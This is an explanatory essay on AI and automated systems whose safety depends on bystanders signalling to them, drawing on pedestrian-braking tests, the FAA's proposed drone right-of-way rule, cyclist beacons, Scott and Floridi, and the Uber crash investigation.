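# AI safety that depends on third parties making themselves machine-readable

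## How safety can come to depend on the people an AI system affects

Some AI systems avoid harming outsiders only if those outsiders first take a step such as carrying a radio beacon, publishing a file that refuses the use of their work, registering their face, or proving that they are human. Clothing is a small example. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes tests in which three cars with automatic emergency braking were sent towards a dummy at night. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like the one on road workers' outfits, two of the three cars did not slow down at all.

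The strips help human drivers, who see points of light moving at the joints and quickly recognise a person walking. The same movement probably interfered with the cars' sensors, though the researchers could not say why, or how many other models share the fault. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied both the street lighting and the clothes. In the brightest light, the Mazda slowed by an average of 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow for a dummy in strips. The Subaru stopped in every run but one. The American motoring club AAA has run similar tests on four vehicles. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

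The *deployer* is the organization that puts an AI system into use and gains from it. A *third party*, or bystander, is someone the system affects who does not run or use it and has not agreed to its use, such as the pedestrian in front of the car or the illustrator whose drawings end up in a training set. People are *legible* to a machine when they present themselves, or their work, in a form that this particular machine can detect and interpret correctly. Legibility therefore depends on the reader, and the same strips can be legible to a driver and a Subaru but not to a Honda.

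The *signal* is whatever the third party must send or display to get protection, such as a beacon, a tag, a file or a credential. A signal is *machine-readable* if software can find it and act on it automatically, though courts and engineers dispute which signals qualify. *Signalling cost* is the money, time, skill, loss of privacy and worry involved in sending the signal. A third party who does not send it, for whatever reason, is *non-cooperative*, a term from aviation that implies no hostility. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice from the US aviation regulator, applies the term to any aircraft that is not broadcasting its location through an approved device, whether the pilot's transmitter has just failed or the pilot never bought one.

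### Signal, detector, rule and default

Every case has the same four parts: a person sends a signal, a detector reads it, a rule determines the response, and a default applies when the detector finds no signal. For example, a photographer who does not want an AI company to train on her pictures puts a file on her website that says so. The company's crawler, a program that copies web pages, looks for the file, parses it, and follows a rule to skip the site. If the crawler finds no file, it follows the default its makers chose.

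The process can fail at any of these points. The photographer may never have heard of the file, the crawler may misread it, or the company may have written a rule that ignores it. In the reflective strip example, the person followed all the ordinary safety advice, and the detector still failed.

The *default for silence* is what the system does when no signal arrives, and it comes in three forms. The system may treat the silent party as *protected*, as a car does when it brakes for any shape that might be a person. It may treat the silent party as *consenting*, as a crawler does when it copies every page that carries no refusal. Or it may treat the silent party as *absent* and act as if nobody were there. Lawyers call a rule *opt-in* if it protects people by forbidding a use until they agree, and *opt-out* if it presumes consent by allowing the use until they refuse. A single regulation can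 mix defaults. The proposed US drone rule would make drones detect and avoid silent aircraft in some airspace but give drones priority over them in much of the rest. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The default, meaning how the system treats people it receives no signal from, usually matters more than the signal. A signal changes the outcome only for the people who send it. The default applies to everyone else, including people who don't know the system exists and people whose signal fails, for example because their beacon has a flat battery. It also determines who bears the consequences of a mistake. A car that treats unclear shapes as people will sometimes stop needlessly and delay its passengers, whereas one that treats them as empty road may hit a pedestrian. A deployer that bears the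 consequences when no signal arrives has a reason to make the signal cheap and reliable, or to manage without it, while one that bears none of them can leave the signal awkward to use.

Protection by default has its own drawbacks. A car that brakes for every plastic bag is a nuisance and perhaps a danger to the traffic behind, and a crawler that needed permission for every page would collect far less. A written default can also fail to protect people. A rule to brake for pedestrians has no effect if the detector misses someone in reflective clothing, so a system whose designers meant to protect everyone can in practice treat some people as absent. Finding this failure requires testing the system, because the rule doesn't show whom the detector misses.

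### How a good average can hide the people who do not signal

Suppose a share *a* of the people who encounter a system send the signal. Call it a *miss* when the system fails to give someone the protection it should. Let *m1* be the miss rate for people who signal and *m0* the miss rate for people who do not. The overall miss rate is then the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

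overall miss rate = a·m1 + (1 − a)·m0

Here is an example with invented numbers. Nine people in ten signal (a = 0.9), the system misses 0.1% of them, and it misses 5% of the silent tenth. The signallers contribute 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% and the silent contribute 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, which makes 0.59% overall. In 100,000 encounters that comes to:

| | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who signal | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
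| People who do not | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.59% | 590 |

A deployer could truthfully advertise that its system works more than 99.4% of the time, even though about 85% of the misses would fall on the tenth of people who don't signal. Each of them would be fifty times as likely to be missed as someone who signals.

If the campaign for the signal succeeds and 99% of people send it, total misses per 100,000 encounters fall by three quarters, from 590 to 149. This is the best argument for asking outsiders to cooperate, since hundreds of people avoid harm by switching on a beacon. For anyone who remains silent, though, the risk is still one in twenty. A deployer that goes by the average will also care less about reducing that risk as the signal becomes more popular. Halving the miss rate for silent people would prevent 250 misses when 90% of people signal, but only 25 when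 99% do.

The formula counts encounters, so if silent people meet the machine more often than others do (road workers meet many cars), their share of the encounters will exceed their share of the population. It also treats *m0* as fixed, but designers who rely on the signal might let the unaided detector get worse. And *m1* is not necessarily smaller than *m0*, since the visible signal made detection worse for the Mazda under bright street lighting.

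Published safety figures can hide gaps in this way. IIHS estimates that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but finds a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The groups in this example differ by lighting rather than by whether people send a signal, but the arithmetic is the same. One remedy is to set a separate limit for the group that the average hides. *Robustness to non-cooperation* means keeping harm to third parties below a stated level even when they send no signal. In the formula, this is a ceiling on *m0* instead of on the overall rate.

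### Costs that fall on users, and marks that the machine carries

Complaints about the burdens AI places on people extend well beyond signalling costs. The law professor Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, argues that AI companies push burdens onto everyone else, from higher electricity bills to the hours that teachers spend dealing with students' misuse of chatbots. People bear most of these burdens whatever they do. A signalling cost is different because people must act, and they do so to protect themselves from the system itself. Solove does object to a form of the consenting default in his remarks on personal data, where he criticizes companies that treat the absence of "iron walls" around online material as permission to take it.

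Users carry burdens too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes how responsibility shifts to operators and users, who become "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame when a complicated system fails, as in the crash of an Uber autonomous vehicle. But users deal with the deployer and may be able to demand training, negotiate a contract or stop using the product, while bystanders usually can't do any of these.

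Bystanders sometimes help a machine even when their own safety does not depend on it. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of robots in city streets, found that a robot that shows its uncertainty can get help from passers-by. The study also warned that this could place an unfair burden on the public and create an expectation of free labour. Passers-by can ignore the robot without harm to themselves, but a pedestrian whom a car cannot detect may be seriously hurt.

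A machine can also display signals for people, rather than relying on people to wear markers that it can read. University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* describes exterior lights that would show people what a driverless car is about to do, in place of a human driver's waves and glances. The deployer pays for the lights, and nobody else has to buy or wear anything, though people still have to see and understand the lights.

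### Scott on legibility

The idea of legibility comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist who used the word for what states do to the societies they govern. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) begins with German forestry in the late eighteenth century. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree and counted the nails left over, which gave them an inventory that foresters could use to estimate the revenue of the whole forest. Later foresters changed the forest to suit the method. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted trees of a single age in straight rows, which made them easier to count and manage. Yields were excellent for the first generation of trees but fell in the second. Peasants who had relied on the old forest for grazing,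 food and raw materials lost them well before yields fell.

Scott thought legibility had benefits as well as harms. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his restatement of the argument for Cato Unbound, gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road too. These names work for locals, but not for someone bleeding after a crash who tells an ambulance dispatcher that she is on the Durham Road. The state's name for it, Route 77, may save her life. The economist Brad DeLong took the point further in a reply for Cato Unbound (2010), arguing that a state cannot protect people from their neighbours if it cannot see them. His example was Flavius Apion, a landlord in the late Roman Empire whose armed men beat tenants who displeased him. But Apion also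 headed the emperor's bureaucracy, so whether being visible to the state protects people also depends on who runs it.

Two more of Scott's cases bear on signals. The first shows that people adapt to whatever the reader counts. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside, and peasants responded by building them with fewer openings, which did lasting harm to their health. In the second, Florence tried to register its population in 1427, and about a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The people who had least to do with the state were the hardest for it to read, which gives reason to doubt that the silent share in the formula above would be a random sample.

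Scott's officials mostly wanted to tax, conscript or manage, whereas the signals here are meant to keep a machine from harming people. Beckmann's assistants also did their own tagging, while a third party who must signal supplies both the marker and the labour. Scott did extend his argument to business, though, writing that "for capitalists, simplification must pay", and he expected the profit motive to make a firm's view even narrower than a state's.

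### Floridi on enveloping

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes the same reshaping from the engineer's side. In robotics, an *envelope* is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. Floridi (2011) argued in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that people had been "enveloping the world" for decades without quite noticing, by making their surroundings fit the limited abilities of machines. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a waterproof box in which a simple mechanism is enough to wash plates, rather than a robot that stands at the sink and washes them as a person would.

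Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains why this works. He separates a task's *difficulty*, the skill it takes, from its *complexity*, the computation it takes. Tying shoelaces is difficult but simple, while chess is easy to learn but very complex. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so engineers rearrange the surroundings to turn a difficult task into a merely complex one. They do this when they lay out a warehouse for robotic shelves. Airports are also partly arranged this way, and Floridi could imagine a driverless shuttle in one long before he could imagine a driverless school bus on the snowy roads around his village.

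In *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2015) warns that people may end up adjusting to the machine because nothing else works. He illustrates this with a parody of a marriage in which spouse A does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and intolerant of mistakes, while spouse H is flexible and increasingly lazy. The couple cannot divorce, so he asks, "who is going to adapt to whom"? As a small-scale example, he describes a house with round walls and high-legged furniture, built to suit a robot vacuum cleaner.

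H in this parody is a user, who gets clean floors in return for adapting to the machine, whereas a third party never chose to use it. A dishwasher's box has nobody inside it, but a street has people in it, so a deployer who wants to envelop a street needs those people to change too. Floridi counts the spread of electronic tags among his examples of enveloping, and a beacon on a cyclist is such a tag.

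In 2015 Floridi credited machines with "the intelligence of a toaster", which no longer describes them. His account allows for this change because he treats enveloping as a trade-off in which the more capable the machine is, the less its surroundings need to change. There is some support for this in the AAA car tests reported by AASHTO Journal, where avoidance of pedestrians at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025 as the braking systems improved. On this view, many signals could be needed only until machines improve. But the balance also depends on what each option costs the deployer, who pays for a better detector but not for a beacon that bystanders buy for themselves. The economics of accidents has long studied this problem.

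## Aircraft that must broadcast their position to keep priority over drones

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a standing set of rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rules would give these drones priority over many crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, generally flying no higher than 400 feet, for work such as delivering parcels and surveying land. At present, the operator of a commercial drone must normally keep it in sight and give way to every other aircraft. Flying beyond that range requires an FAA waiver, and applicants have to explain how their drones will avoid other traffic.

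Drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight could do a lot of good. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how rescuers in North Carolina used drones to find survivors and passable roads after Hurricane Helene in 2024. The line-of-sight rule hindered some of the most useful flights, such as a long run down a flooded highway. But gliders, balloons, helicopters and crop dusters already use the same low airspace, and their pilots are third parties to a drone delivery. Whether a drone avoids them depends on how it detects them.

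### How a drone detects an aircraft

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that most of the thousand-plus waivers the FAA had approved were for drones that rely on other aircraft to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) Out is the standard equipment for this. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and transmits it by radio at least once a second, along with altitude and speed. A receiver (ADS-B In) on the drone or on the ground picks up the message, and the operator or the drone's software steers clear. One drone company told GAO that its drones could pick up a broadcasting aircraft from a few miles away.

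The method has weaknesses even when everyone cooperates. Hills block the signal at low altitude, and anyone who jams or fakes GPS can corrupt the position. Too many transmitters can also overload the radio frequencies, which is why the FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit on them and would also bar Part 108 drones from doing so. As a result, a pilot who buys a transmitter becomes visible to drones but does not see them on the ADS-B display.

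*Electronic conspicuity* devices are smaller, portable transmitters that suit aircraft with no electrical system. The FAA plans to define a low-cost version that pilots could use "solely to retain right-of-way" over drones, according to the proposal as quoted in *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, a news report from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA already has a standard for a similar beacon, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development cost. Government tests of portable devices in 2024 showed that the signal weakens depending on the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's construction, and that these losses can multiply.

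A drone may also fail to detect an aircraft that carries a working beacon. AOPA (2025), in its formal comments on the rule, points out that the new devices would transmit only to other aircraft, not to ground stations. A drone that gets its traffic data from the ground would miss their signals, and the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver.

Other *detect-and-avoid* sensors need nothing from the aircraft they detect. Cameras can watch the whole sky around a drone, but they have difficulty telling aircraft from birds, and clouds can block their view. Microphones can recognise the sound of particular propellers, but wind and traffic interfere, so they work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar works day and night but can have a short range and is hard to move. FAA officials call these methods *non-cooperative* surveillance and call reading an aircraft's broadcast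 *cooperative* surveillance. General aviation groups told GAO that the safest drone would use both.

### Who would have to give way

The proposal starts from a presumption that the drone has the right of way. As the FAA summarises it, a crewed aircraft would keep priority in four situations:

- It is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device.
- It is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports.
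- It is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over a Category 5 area, the highest of the proposal's classes of population density.

Drones would have to be able to detect silent aircraft for themselves only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The combined effect is as follows:

| Where the crewed aircraft is | Who gives way if it broadcasts | Who gives way if it is silent | Must the drone be able to detect it if it is silent? |
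|---|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace | Drone | Drone | Yes |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone | Drone | Yes |
| Taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | Drone | No |
| Anywhere else | Drone | Crewed aircraft | No |

Suppose a balloon without a transmitter is drifting over farmland at 300 feet when a delivery drone approaches. Under the proposal, the balloon would have to give way, although it may be unable to move aside in time, and the drone would not need to carry anything that could detect it. If the balloonist switched on an approved beacon, the drone would have to give way instead.

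An aircraft taking off from a country airstrip would have priority even if it were not broadcasting its position, but the drone would not need a sensor that could detect it. The proposal tries to cover this gap by keeping drones away from airports, heliports and seaplane bases. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents recreational pilots, objects that seaplanes often travel far from designated bases, according to General Aviation News' *Proposed rules would give drones right of way under 400 feet AGL* (2025).

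Priority could also change during a flight. If a beacon's battery runs out over open country, the pilot must give way to drones but may believe that drones must still give way. AOPA similarly worries that a pilot could cross from one population category to another without realising it. It also reads the FAA's explanatory text as giving drones priority in "shielded areas" close to structures, apparently even over aircraft that do broadcast. If that reading is right, these areas are an exception to the bottom row of the table.

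### Who flies without a transmitter, and what it would cost them

At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and so cannot run standard ADS-B Out, according to AOPA. They include gliders, balloons and some vintage aeroplanes. The total number of aircraft that do not broadcast must be higher, because the law requires ADS-B Out only in certain airspace, and crop dusters and some helicopters can spend their whole working lives outside it. The FAA also lets crews on sensitive police or defence missions switch their transmitters off, and Congress has barred it from requiring transmitters on some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers. Many of the aircraft that do not broadcast fly low, where the drones would be.

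Under the proposal, pilots who don't broadcast their position would be expected to avoid drones that they will often fail to see. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled pilots' chances of spotting small drones near airports. The chance was far below 50% in every case and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. Part 108 would also allow much larger drones, which should be easier to see, but many delivery drones are small.

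The low-cost portable device has no settled price, because in January 2026 the FAA was still asking which standard it should meet. The aviation news service AIN reported in *FAA’s BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) that balloon operators complained about the cost and added weight of what they called a nonexistent technology.

Some pilots also object to the loss of privacy. ADS-B messages are unencrypted, and one pilots' group told GAO that its members feared the authorities would use them to enforce noise rules. The law stops the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation based on ADS-B data alone, but the agency may use the data in an investigation that began with a complaint. The EAA wants any portable device to be completely anonymous. *FAA Reopening Comment Period for UAS BVLOS* (2026), a notice from the crop dusters' association NAAA, describes such devices as providing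 anonymity, though the FAA was still asking whether they could.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea as "not tenable" because of the cost and burden. Pilots who rarely expect to meet a drone are better off with a choice than a mandate, but those who fly low every day would face much the same cost as under a mandate, because without the equipment they would share the air with drones that need not give way. The EAA said this asked pilots to either "partially underwrite" a lucrative drone industry or "risk life and limb" without the equipment.

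### Should the aircraft or the drone adapt?

AOPA argues that the burden should fall on drone operators, as the newcomers. Owners of crewed aircraft have bought expensive mandatory equipment for decades, and they pay taxes and fees into the fund that supports the aviation system, which drone operators have not had to do. Right-of-way rules have also traditionally favoured the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and many drones can stop and hover. AOPA therefore wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, in all airspace. It supports portable beacons as an additional safeguard and suggests that the government subsidise them, as it did with rebates before an ADS-B mandate took effect in 2020.

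Drone companies reply that the extra sensors create safety risks of their own. They add weight, and one company told GAO that a heavier drone is more dangerous if it hits an aircraft. *Rulemaking Watch*, Ambrose's review of the later comments, reports that the delivery company Wing opposes a requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast because it would add weight and complexity without a matching benefit in every use. The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, wants all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast their position, and would have drones give way to them in return. Some commenters went further and told the FAA that compulsory broadcasting was the "only viable" way to manage the risk.

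Broadcasting also has benefits unrelated to drones, such as making a glider easier for other pilots to avoid. NBAA, which represents business aviation, supports electronic conspicuity for all airspace users. AOPA says that glider, balloon and ultralight pilots have been requesting portable devices for years. A good, cheap beacon would be worth having for these pilots even without drones, which weakens the complaint that they would be paying entirely for someone else's business.

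Still, the claim that nothing else is workable looks too strong, because part of the drone industry rejects it. Amazon Prime Air told the FAA that every Part 108 drone needs detect-and-avoid equipment, citing data from its own deliveries. According to Ambrose, it argued that drones must avoid birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles as well as aircraft that aren't broadcasting, and birds don't broadcast their position. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since companies that already use this equipment would lose less from such a rule than rivals that would have to buy it.

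The technical evidence supports using both broadcasts and independent sensors. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion and criticises the FAA for using population density to decide where different rules apply. Population density helps estimate how many people a falling drone might hurt, but it is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to meet an aircraft, because a sparsely populated area can have frequent low-altitude traffic. CSIS would require independent sensors wherever drones have a meaningful chance of meeting crewed aircraft that aren't broadcasting, and would encourage wider broadcasting over the longer term.

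Collisions have been rare so far. Federal accident investigators told GAO that they had opened 37 drone investigations since 2006 and attributed five of them to mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft. But during those years most drones had to stay within their operators' sight and give way to all other aircraft, so this record is weak evidence of how safe the proposed arrangement would be.

### The comments and the final rule

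The idea of tying priority to equipment came from an FAA advisory committee in 2022. AOPA, which took part and dissented, says all the committee's industry leaders came from the drone community. The FAA told GAO that the committee's version did not account for low-flying aircraft without transmitters, or for police and military crews who switch theirs off. The FAA then proposed a version with the exceptions for busy airspace, airports and dense population.

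About 3,100 comments arrived by October 2025, and more than half discussed the right of way. The FAA reported great interest in portable devices, and a smaller group that opposed new equipment for crewed aircraft and wanted drones to bear more of the cost. On 28 January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days, with seven questions:

1. Which alternative devices are available today, and can they tell the user when they stop working?
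2. Do they serve the same purpose as ADS-B Out, offer other benefits or allow anonymity?
3. If none is available, how soon after approval of a standard could one reach the market?
4. Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out?
5. Is there any reason not to use an existing industry standard, or are there others to consider?
6. What are the drawbacks of requiring a warning when the device fails?
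7. How else could crewed aircraft make themselves electronically detectable?

All seven questions concern equipment on crewed aircraft. None covers the cost of putting better sensors on drones or how well those sensors work, although the notice acknowledged substantial comment on detect-and-avoid requirements.

The FAA eventually wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their location electronically, with the first parts of such a system working by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA had not set out the steps needed to achieve this. It recommended that the FAA establish roles, estimated costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

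The final version of Part 108 is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under review in early December. The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July, according to Ryan. Ambrose predicted that, if the FAA followed the later comments, the final rule would reaffirm priority for crewed aircraft in at least some low-altitude airspace and require drones to carry some form of electronic conspicuity. Pilots who don't broadcast their position would then have no legal duty to give way in that airspace, but drones would still need sensors that could detect their aircraft.

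## Pedestrians and cyclists around self-driving vehicles

People on foot and on bicycles have never needed electronic equipment to use a road. Bicycle makers, engineers and AI researchers have nevertheless proposed that pedestrians and cyclists should help automated cars by carrying a beacon or by moving in ways that software can predict. Robotaxis have already driven hundreds of millions of miles among people who carry no beacon, which provides evidence of how well automated cars work without beacons.

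### How a beacon would reach a car

A beacon would use *cellular vehicle-to-everything* radio (C-V2X), which lets nearby road users send short messages straight to each other instead of through a phone mast. The device could be a phone or a unit built into a bicycle. It would work in four steps:

1. The device works out its position, speed and heading, mainly from satellite signals.
2. It broadcasts them in a *personal safety message*, on frequencies around 5.9 GHz. Cars send a similar message ten times a second.
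3. A receiver in the car projects both paths a few seconds ahead and checks whether they cross.
4. If they do, the car warns its driver or brakes.

Radio's main advantage over a camera is that it can reveal a cyclist hidden behind a delivery van. It could also help human drivers, who miss people too.

A phone's satellite position is typically off by several metres, and by more between tall buildings, while a traffic lane is only three or four metres wide. A car relying on that position may be unable to tell a pedestrian waiting at the kerb from one who has stepped into the road. If it brakes for both, it will stop constantly, and if it waits to be sure, the warning may come too late. A device with a flat battery sends no position.

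NHTSA's *Research on Connected Vehicle Technology* (2024), a report to Congress from the US road safety regulator, describes tests of the radio itself. With few devices and a clear line of sight, messages arrived fast enough for safety uses. Interference from other wireless devices, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot in a nearby vehicle, shortened the range, in some cases to about 25 metres. A rough calculation shows why that matters. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second is:

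stopping distance = 1.5v + v² / (2 × 7)

This is about 26 metres at 25 mph and 59 metres at 45 mph. NHTSA likewise concluded that a range of 25 metres would be too short to protect pedestrians and cyclists, even at low speeds.

Performance also dropped when 250 devices were operating within 300 metres of each other, and a busy city junction could exceed that number if every phone transmitted. The remedy is for each device to transmit less often, which can delay warnings.

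A beacon is also useless unless the car has a receiver. If a share *a* of cyclists carry beacons, a share *r* of cars have receivers, and the two are independent, the system can work in only a·r of encounters. With half of each group equipped, that is one encounter in four. Early buyers would pay full price for partial protection, and they could not tell which nearby cars had received their signal.

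According to NHTSA, installers of these systems often assume that many pedestrians and cyclists will carry no device. *Cooperative perception* is one way around this: a sensor on a car or at the roadside detects a person and broadcasts a message on that person's behalf. This would shift the burden of signalling from the cyclist to the city or the car's owner. However, several sensors might report the same person, and the available frequencies do not have room for all the extra messages. NHTSA did not expect this to matter in the near or medium term, because most installations were still small.

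### Who proposed beacons, and who objected

The best-known proposal came from the bicycle industry. At the Geneva Motor Show in 2019, Manuel Marsilio, general manager of the Confederation of the European Bicycle Industry, said that "bicycles will definitely have to communicate with other vehicles". He argued that cyclists are hard for human drivers to see and predict, and even harder for automated systems to detect. The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos* reported that the Bicycle Association of Great Britain supported him. Streetsblog Los Angeles' *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive?* reported that, when a journalist pressed him, Marsilio said he could imagine sensors becoming mandatory for cyclists. It suggested that the industry might see the sensors as another product to sell.

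In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress only called for research on the idea. Section 24219 directed NHTSA to extend its work on communication between vehicles and pedestrians to cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and to report on whether existing frequencies could support it. The section does not require anyone to carry a beacon. *Driving towards dystopia?* (2025), an article from the British cycle insurer ETA, therefore overstates beacons' status when it says they have an "official seal of approval" in America. The article also says that Bosch, Audi, Shimano and Trek have joined forces to lobby for them.

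The National Association of City Transportation Officials, which represents American cities, has said it should be non-negotiable that automated vehicles operate safely without relying on external sensors. The European Cyclists' Federation, quoted by the news site Streetsblog USA, asked whether children walking to school should carry devices too. It argued that cities already know how to protect people by lowering speeds, moving cars elsewhere and building separate paths. Streetsblog USA added that old people, poor people and anyone who had lost their phone would be blamed for getting hit. ETA shares this concern, which bears on how courts divide the blame for an accident.

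Researchers who work on beacons do not necessarily want cars to depend on them. Anthony Rowe, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, fitted a bicycle with instruments that predict its movements and send the predictions to nearby cars. He said he would not be happy to ride it every day but hoped that a phone would eventually replace the instruments. He saw the information from bicycles as a way to compensate for human drivers' weaknesses while people still do most of the driving.

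These objections are much stronger against beacons that are mandatory or that designers rely on than against voluntary ones. A cyclist who likes the idea loses little by trying a beacon, but designers who rely on beacons have less reason to improve detection of people without them.

### Asking people to behave predictably

Pedestrians and cyclists need no equipment to behave predictably. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, told The Verge that developers did not need to build software for every oddity, such as a person on a pogo stick in the road. He suggested that they work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected on his blog that the industry had promised to eliminate traffic deaths and was now making that promise conditional on everyone else changing their behavior.

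Ng's request is reasonable up to a point. Road safety has always relied on people following rules, including not stepping in front of a moving car, whoever is driving it. Formal models of safe driving also assume some reasonable behaviour from others. But small children, drunk people and people with dementia can't be relied on to comply, and most adults sometimes cross in the wrong place, so a car that is safe only around lawful pedestrians will put many people at risk.

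People have changed their behaviour for cars before. Historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how people walked, played and sold goods in American city streets in the early twentieth century, and how the public mostly blamed drivers when cars killed pedestrians. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 mph. Car dealers and their allies campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it.

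Motoring groups then worked to change how pedestrians behaved. A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The word is older than the 1920s, although ETA credits the car lobby with coining it then. Norton says motoring groups spread it through safety campaigns that ridiculed people for crossing where they liked, and that cities eventually wrote the new expectations into law. Los Angeles adopted an influential set of pedestrian rules in 1925.

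Cars brought large benefits, and separating people from fast traffic prevented some deaths, but the campaign for that separation also made it normal to ask what the pedestrian had done wrong. In *What needs to be done*, the charity Cycling UK fears that something similar could happen again. It expects that if automated and human-driven cars shared the roads for a long period, the result would be chaotic, and rules to stop pedestrians and cyclists "disrupting" traffic would become more likely. It wants vehicles to detect people reliably and predict their movements. Cyclists now negotiate with drivers through hand signals and eye contact, and the charity says that if those stop working, someone will have to develop a safe and convenient alternative.

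### How Uber's test car classified a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed, and signs on the central reservation told pedestrians to use one 380 feet away. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did in the last six seconds:

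| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
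| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors picked her up in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object and failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

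When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also not designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. It relied on the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

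The car had enough information to save Herzberg without a beacon, though one identifying her as a pedestrian might have settled the classification. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes and brakes to reduce the force of a crash.

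### People whom detectors read badly

Herzberg broke a traffic rule, but the tests with reflective strips showed that cars can also fail to detect people who follow standard safety advice. Kidd and Spivey also tested white clothing and a reflective jacket, with the cars travelling at 40 km/h. Across all the outfits and lighting levels, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

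Making pedestrians easier for people to see did not reliably help the cars. As street lighting increased, the Mazda did better when the dummy wore black but slowed less when it wore white, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). Kidd and Spivey suggested that the sensors may not be good enough, or that the software is not robust enough to handle differences in how people look at night. The Subaru largely avoided these failures, which shows that a manufacturer could already sell such a car.

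IIHS president David Harkey called the situation "untenable" and said that some manufacturers needed to adjust their systems. Public agencies still advise people to wear reflective clothing at night, and Kidd told Streetsblog USA (2025) that they should continue. The advice makes sense because most cars still have human drivers, but it leaves pedestrians trying to be recognizable to both human drivers and automated systems, without knowing which is controlling an approaching car.

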